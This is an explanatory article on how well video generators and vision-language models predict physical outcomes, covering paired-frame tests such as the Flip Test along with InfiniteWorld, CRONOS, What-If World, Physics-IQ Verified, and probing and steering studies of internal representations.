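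One simulated pair shows a 20-centimetre-wide cube near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in the first frame, so it stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the second, so it tips and falls. If the cube sits square to the desk, it overhangs by 7.1 centimetres in the first frame and 12.9 in the second. The camera, colours and lighting are the same in both. The models also received a written prompt saying that the box either stays or falls "depending on how far it overhangs", which is the quantity that determines the outcome.

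None of the 11 video models got this pair right. Six made the box fall in both videos, and one made it fall in the first and stay in the second. The other four each produced at least one video whose outcome was unclear or disputed. No model got any of the 15 box pairs right.

A model solves a pair only if both videos show the right outcome, so one that tossed a coin for each frame would solve ½ × ½ = 25% of the pairs. More generally, suppose a model ignores the box's position and makes it fall with probability p, whichever frame it gets. It is right with probability 1 − p on the first frame and p on the second, so it solves the pair with probability

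p(1 − p)

This is 25% when p is one half, 9% when p is 0.9, and zero when the box always falls. A model that ignores the position and predicts one outcome more often than the other would therefore be expected to score below 25%.

### Results for 11 video models

Two Gemini models watched each generated video and named the outcome it showed, without seeing the starting frame or the right answer. A video counted as correct only if both judges named the right outcome. The best model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 5.3% of the simulated pairs and 31.3% of the real ones, an average of 18.3%. No model did better than 5.3% on the simulated pairs. Here are the results for all 300 pairs:

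| | Solved | Same outcome twice | Outcomes swapped | Unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, simulated | 8 | 100 | 4 | 38 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, real | 47 | 86 | 4 | 13 |
| All 11 models, simulated | 60 | 857 | 42 | 691 |
| All 11 models, real | 307 | 912 | 55 | 376 |

The judges were imperfect (one agreed with a person on 79% of 600 videos), so even a perfect model would lose some points. But the models solved only 6% of the simulated pairs with two clear outcomes, because in 89% of those pairs they produced the same outcome twice. Unclear videos therefore aren't the main reason for the low scores.

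Comparing the "solved" and "swapped" columns is more informative than comparing scores with 25%. A model that ignores the change should swap the two outcomes as often as it gets both right, since each has probability p(1 − p). On the simulated pairs, the totals are fairly close, at 60 solved and 42 swapped. On the real pairs, they are 307 and 55, so the models did respond to something in those pictures, although they usually repeated the same outcome on these pairs too.

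Luo and colleagues suspect that familiar visual cues, such as a ring clearly wider than its post, are responsible. Some real pairs also differ in ways that are easy to see. In the easiest task, a hand holds either the smaller or the larger of two cups above the other, and the models solved an average of 53% of those pairs. The average was 4.5% for pairs showing an object at the edge of a table. "Real" is a loose description, because the researchers filmed only 59 of the 300 frames. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills, for which nobody filmed the outcome.

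A model might also change its prediction whenever anything in the picture moves. To check for this, the researchers made groups of four frames at equal steps. For example, 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of the box might hang over the edge. Only the middle step crosses the tipping point, so a model that follows the physics should change its answer there and nowhere else. The researchers calculated

selective sensitivity = (share of crossing steps where the outcome changes) − (share of other steps where it changes)

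This score ranged from −0.07 to +0.07 for the video models, and none was distinguishable from zero. Each model made only one video per frame, and generators start from random noise, so some outcomes probably changed by chance. This should affect all three steps equally, so it could hide a real tendency for outcomes to change more at the middle step only by making it harder to measure. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the others, which gives a score of 0.46.

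The last test used 30 frames per scene, running from clearly safe to clearly past the tipping point, for four of the simulated tasks. The researchers plotted how often a model showed the event, such as a fall, at each position. The three video models produced almost flat lines. The event became at most six percentage points more common across the tipping point, compared with 62 for Gemini 4 Argon, another vision-language model. The flat lines rule out the explanation that the video models just place the tipping point slightly wrong. Even at the two ends of the range, their predictions depended on the task and hardly at all on the object's position.

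### Which stage goes wrong?

To predict the box's future as video, a model has to perceive where the box is, work out what will happen to it, and draw the result. Visual De-animation, a 2017 system by Jiajun Wu and colleagues, kept these steps separate. One part recovered the objects from the image, a physics engine moved them, and a graphics engine drew the new frames. A video generator does all three steps in one network, so Luo and colleagues tried to find the faulty step by comparing the generator with systems that skip a step or carry it out explicitly.

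They first removed the need to predict. The prompt now stated the right outcome, for instance that the box falls, and the model only had to draw it. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 went from 18.3% of pairs to 73.7%. It could therefore draw most of the outcomes it had failed to predict, though it still missed over a quarter of the pairs. (Only one judge scored this version, which makes it slightly more lenient.)

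They then used Gemini 4 Argon in three ways, each time with the same starting frame and the same neutral description. It either answered directly, wrote code to measure the image before answering, or also rebuilt the scene in MuJoCo and ran it:

| Method | Real pairs solved | Sweep frames right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| Measuring with code | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| Measuring, then simulating | over 91% | 98.1% |

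The direct answers were worst near the tipping point. At the two positions closest to it, 38% were right, which is about what guessing would give with 32 frames. Measuring removed almost all of these errors. The physics engine changed the answer in only four of 761 runs, three times for the better.

These results establish that the starting frame contains enough information to predict the outcome. Luo and colleagues also conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state of the scene. That is plausible, but when the prompt states the outcome, the model no longer has to perceive the box's position or work out what follows from it. Gemini 4 Argon does the second step easily once it has the measurements, but a video model may not. To test the steps separately, the prompt could give the measurement instead of the outcome, for instance that the box's centre is 2.9 centimetres past the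 edge. If the model then made only the boxes that should fall do so, its perception would have been at fault, but if it still made every box fall, it would have been failing to apply the physics.

This use of inverse graphics differs from the earlier one because a separate agent, not the video model, rebuilds the scene. The tester can then check the video against the agent's measurements, which could extend this kind of audit to ordinary photographs, whose outcome nobody has recorded. But the agent's reconstruction has to be right, and a single picture doesn't fully determine the scene. When a stack of books leaned on a prop, the simulating agent sometimes rebuilt it as a stack that could stand by itself, and it solved only half of those pairs. It also took about ten minutes per frame. The physics engine may have looked redundant because one measurement decides the outcome of each of these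 scenes. In a scene where several objects collide in turn, measuring the first frame would probably not be enough.

### Unfamiliar physics

The Flip Test always uses normal physics, so a model with the right expectations only has to interpret the picture correctly. *InfiniteWorld* tests models on videos where the picture is clear but the usual expectations can be wrong. Of its 3,382 simulated videos, some have ordinary physics and others have changed gravity, friction, bounciness, air resistance or a sideways force on moving objects. The tested models answer questions about videos rather than generate them.

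Each of the 15,229 questions came in five versions with identical wording. One had no video. The other four had either the simulator's original frames or frames restyled by a video model, in the right order or shuffled. If a model does as well without the frames as with them, the video isn't helping. This control was necessary because it was possible to score well on some questions without the video. In one task, models had to estimate quantities such as the ratio of two successive bounce heights. Always giving the same few answers, chosen after looking at the answer key, earned 58.4%, more than any tested model scored with the frames.

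The most revealing task asks which physical factor has changed, with four options that always include "no change". The first column of figures below can be worked out from the published scores, and the other two are published directly:

| Model, with ordered frames | Chose "no change" when physics was normal | Chose "no change" when physics was altered | Named the altered factor |
|---|---|---|---|
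| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 64% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 10% | 59% |

Qwen3.8-27B seems to rely more on its prior expectations than on the video. Without any frames, it answered "no change" to 95% of the questions about altered scenes. With the frames, that fell to 64%, but it still named the altered factor less often than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "no change" for only 10% of the altered scenes, partly because it gave that answer less often in general. It also missed most of the scenes in which nothing had changed. For both models, the share of "no change" answers was about 27 points higher for normal scenes than for altered ones. Sol's advantage is that it could often identify what was different.

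Sol also used the motion. Shuffling the frames lowered its overall score from 55.9% to 43.8%, while Qwen2-VL-7B's score barely changed. But Sol was poor at judging how much a factor had changed. When a new video had the same altered factor as two reference videos but to a different degree, Sol recognised the mismatch only 32% of the time. The format may have caused some of these errors, because the frames had no time stamps, which makes speeds and accelerations hard to estimate.

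### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

A world model's prediction should change if a box is moved past an edge, but not if the box is repainted. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) focused on whether the quality of generated videos survives changes that don't affect the physics, though they also included some that do. They used Unreal Engine to render objects that fall off an edge, collide, or roll behind something and reappear. For each event, they varied the camera viewpoint, the scene, and the object's type and appearance. A single frame doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so they compared each generated video with several physically possible continuations and kept the best match.

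The strongest of the open models they tested, MiniMax-H3, produced a video that passed all their checks only 36% of the time. To measure the effect of a change, they calculated

sensitivity = (average difference in quality between versions of a scene) / (average difference in quality between repeated runs)

A value above 1 means that the change affects quality more than rerunning the model with different random numbers. Changing an object's appearance reduced quality the least. Changing the viewpoint reduced it a lot, even though the event stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' predictions depend on the viewpoint. The scoring could also account for some of the effect, because a program that reconstructs an object's shape may do better from some angles than others.

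This score compares the quality of the videos, not what happens in them, so a model that made every object fall would score as very consistent if its videos were equally good. CRONOS and the Flip Test therefore complement each other, and a model should have to pass both.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the starting frame fixed and changes the instructions. It uses 319 pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerates gently or hard. A vision-language model judges whether the two actions differ as requested, whether the motion diverges as physics predicts, whether the background stays the same, and whether the final outcomes differ in the right way. The paired score is the average of these four judgments.

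Grok Imagine had the highest paired score, 51.7%, and got the outcome right in 45.1% of pairs. Four open models averaged about 28%, barely above the 25% that a model would score by ignoring the prompt and returning the same video twice. Such a model would pass the background check every time and fail the other three checks.

The ranking also changes when the videos are judged singly, with Seedance 2.0 first at 69.5% but third on paired scores at 41.8%. Cai and colleagues stress failures that no single video would reveal, but these seem to be a minority, since most of the pairs that failed contained a video with a visible fault. Only 314 pairs passed all the single-video checks, out of nearly 2,900 if every model completed every pair, and 8.3% of those 314 failed on the outcome.

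Across the nine models, outcomes were right in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or extent of an action, 14.2% of pairs that changed how slippery a surface was, and 7.4% of pairs that changed an object's mass. The models may respond mainly to changes with a familiar look. In many training videos, a hard push looks different from a gentle one, while a heavy cup looks just like a light one. Friction is not obviously harder to simulate than force, so difficulty does not obviously explain the gap between those two results.

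In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple two-dimensional scenes of moving and colliding shapes. The models predicted well under conditions like those in training but badly under others. When a test scene resembled different training examples in different respects, the models gave priority to matches in colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. For instance, a model trained on balls of one colour and squares of another could turn a ball into a square if the ball had the squares' colour.

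A ball's motion depends on its velocity and not its colour, so a model that prioritises colour over velocity is relying on a shortcut. These models were trained from scratch on toy scenes, and large generators may not behave the same way, but Gu and Yan found something similar with their simulated machines. They gave four video models example clips to learn from, and the models favoured clips of a machine that looked like the one in the question over clips of a machine that obeyed the same law. Such tests need known forces as well as video, because a machine whose mass, weight and friction all double swings freely in exactly the same way and differs only in its response to a push.

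### How prompts and scoring affect the results

Small choices about prompts and scoring can change how models rank in these tests, as the history of Physics-IQ shows. To build this benchmark, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments, including falling dominoes, flowing liquids and mirrors, from three angles, twice each. A model gets the opening of a video and must generate the next five seconds. The score depends on how closely the generated video matches the real recording in where, when and how strongly things move, and in its pixels. The benchmark's best-known finding is that realistic-looking videos are not necessarily physically accurate.

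Each experiment is filmed twice, and the overlap between the two recordings serves as the maximum score, because a real event doesn't repeat exactly. If the recordings overlap by 0.6 on some measure and a generated video overlaps with the first by 0.3, the model has achieved half of the maximum.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, re-examined the benchmark and found faults in more than half of its 198 test videos. For 69 videos, the prompt was unclear or wrong. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating the ball's speed, and a model made the ball stop before reaching the duck. In 59 videos, something other than the experiment, such as the movement of the apparatus, affected the score.

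The researchers retested six models after rewriting the prompts to suit each one, removing the irrelevant movement, and giving every video equal weight. Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third and P-Video from fourth to last, which reversed the order of four of the 15 pairs of models. The new prompts raised every model's score except Wan 2.2's. Sora 2 gained the most, partly because the camera in its videos stopped moving. Removing irrelevant movement lowered every model's score. Weighting the videos equally raised every score but did not change the ranking.

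Sora 2 also did noticeably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a published score for a commercial model may not apply to the version in use a few months later.

The Flip Test avoids some of these problems because its judges only have to name an outcome, and both frames of a pair get the same prompt. An awkward prompt could still push a model towards one outcome, so the order of models a point or two apart may not mean much. Wording is less likely to explain the flat lines across the tipping point, particularly since vision-language models could find the answer in the same frames.

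### Physical information inside the models

A model may still contain physical information that its outputs don't show. For example, a simple classifier could extract slightly more of this information from V-JEPA 2's representations than its surprise scores reflected. A video generator might likewise represent how far the box overhangs but lose that detail when generating the video.

Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple programs like that classifier. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that video encoders carry information about speed, direction of motion and whether an event is possible. This information is spread across many features. Separating possible from impossible events took about 20 independent features, and reading the direction of motion took 40 to 50, rising to as many as 80 near the output.

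Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *MultiEcho*, measured how much of this information reaches the output. They simulated nine physical systems, changed one property at a time, such as the stiffness of a spring, and gave the clips to five released models. Then they tried to recover the property's value from each model's response. Their score, R², is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average value. For Cosmos3-Nano, a video generator from NVIDIA, the typical scores were:

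| Recovering the property from | Median R² |
|---|---|
| The encoded input clip | 0.986 |
| The true next frame | 0.972 |
| The generated next frame, no prompt | 0.776 |
| The generated next frame, with a prompt and stronger guidance | 0.530 |

So the generated frame had lost information that was available in the input, and it lost more when the model followed a written prompt closely. This fits the reply but isn't strong support for it, because the encoded clip is a compressed copy of the video. A property that shows in the video will usually show in the copy, whether or not the model has inferred any physics.

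Zhu and Zhang also distinguish whether a response is readable from whether it is accurate. Two other models, C-JEPA and LeWM, predict internal representations instead of pixels. When the researchers changed a spring, a bounce or the flow of heat by smaller and smaller amounts, the error in these models' predicted effects stayed about as large as the true effects, so predicting no effect would have been about as accurate.

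A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To check whether the network uses it, researchers change the internal activity and see whether the output changes too, a method called steering. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tests this in three video generators with a rolling ball. In runs where the ball rolled left, the researchers pushed the internal activity in the direction that a probe associated with rolling right. This could reverse the ball in all three models. As a control, they also pushed towards the left, which should change nothing.

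That is good evidence that the models use an internal signal for direction. But direction was the simplest property for which the researchers found a usable signal, and a generator has to represent it somehow to draw the ball moving. Whether a box's centre is past the edge is different, because a generator would have to measure that first and then work out the box's motion from it.

Results for other properties are mixed. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that steering along one direction was enough to make the representations in VideoMAE, an older video encoder, look either more or less physically plausible. The study of video encoders found that steering motion along any single direction had almost no effect. Both studies measured changes inside the model, not in generated video.

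Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, explain how a property can be readable from a network's internal state but hard to steer. They trained a network on a toy world of two moving discs, seen only as a strip of light and dark values. Probes could read the discs' positions, but steering along those probes did not move the discs in the network's next prediction. A method that learned to translate positions directly into the internal state did move them, by producing something close to a picture of the next frame. The network seems to have been refining an image, from which positions can be read even if the network never calculated them.

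The same approach could settle the question for the Flip Test. A researcher would train a probe on some scenes to estimate the box's distance from the tipping point using a video generator's internal activations, then test it on other scenes very close to that point. The probe should beat one trained on the raw pixels, since otherwise it may be computing the distance itself. If it fails, that suggests the model doesn't encode the distance, or at least not in a form a simple probe can read. If it succeeds, the researcher would shift the internal distance across the tipping point without changing the starting frame, and compare the result with that of an equal shift that doesn't cross it. If the box falls only after the shift that crosses the tipping point, the model can use the distance to produce the right outcome, so the signal must normally be too weak or get lost before it affects the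 video. If neither shift has any effect, the model probably contains the information but doesn't use it, although a better steering method might show otherwise.

The difference matters less to someone who uses the generated videos to plan a robot's movements. The robot will rely on the video when it pushes the box, and in the video the box falls no matter where it started.
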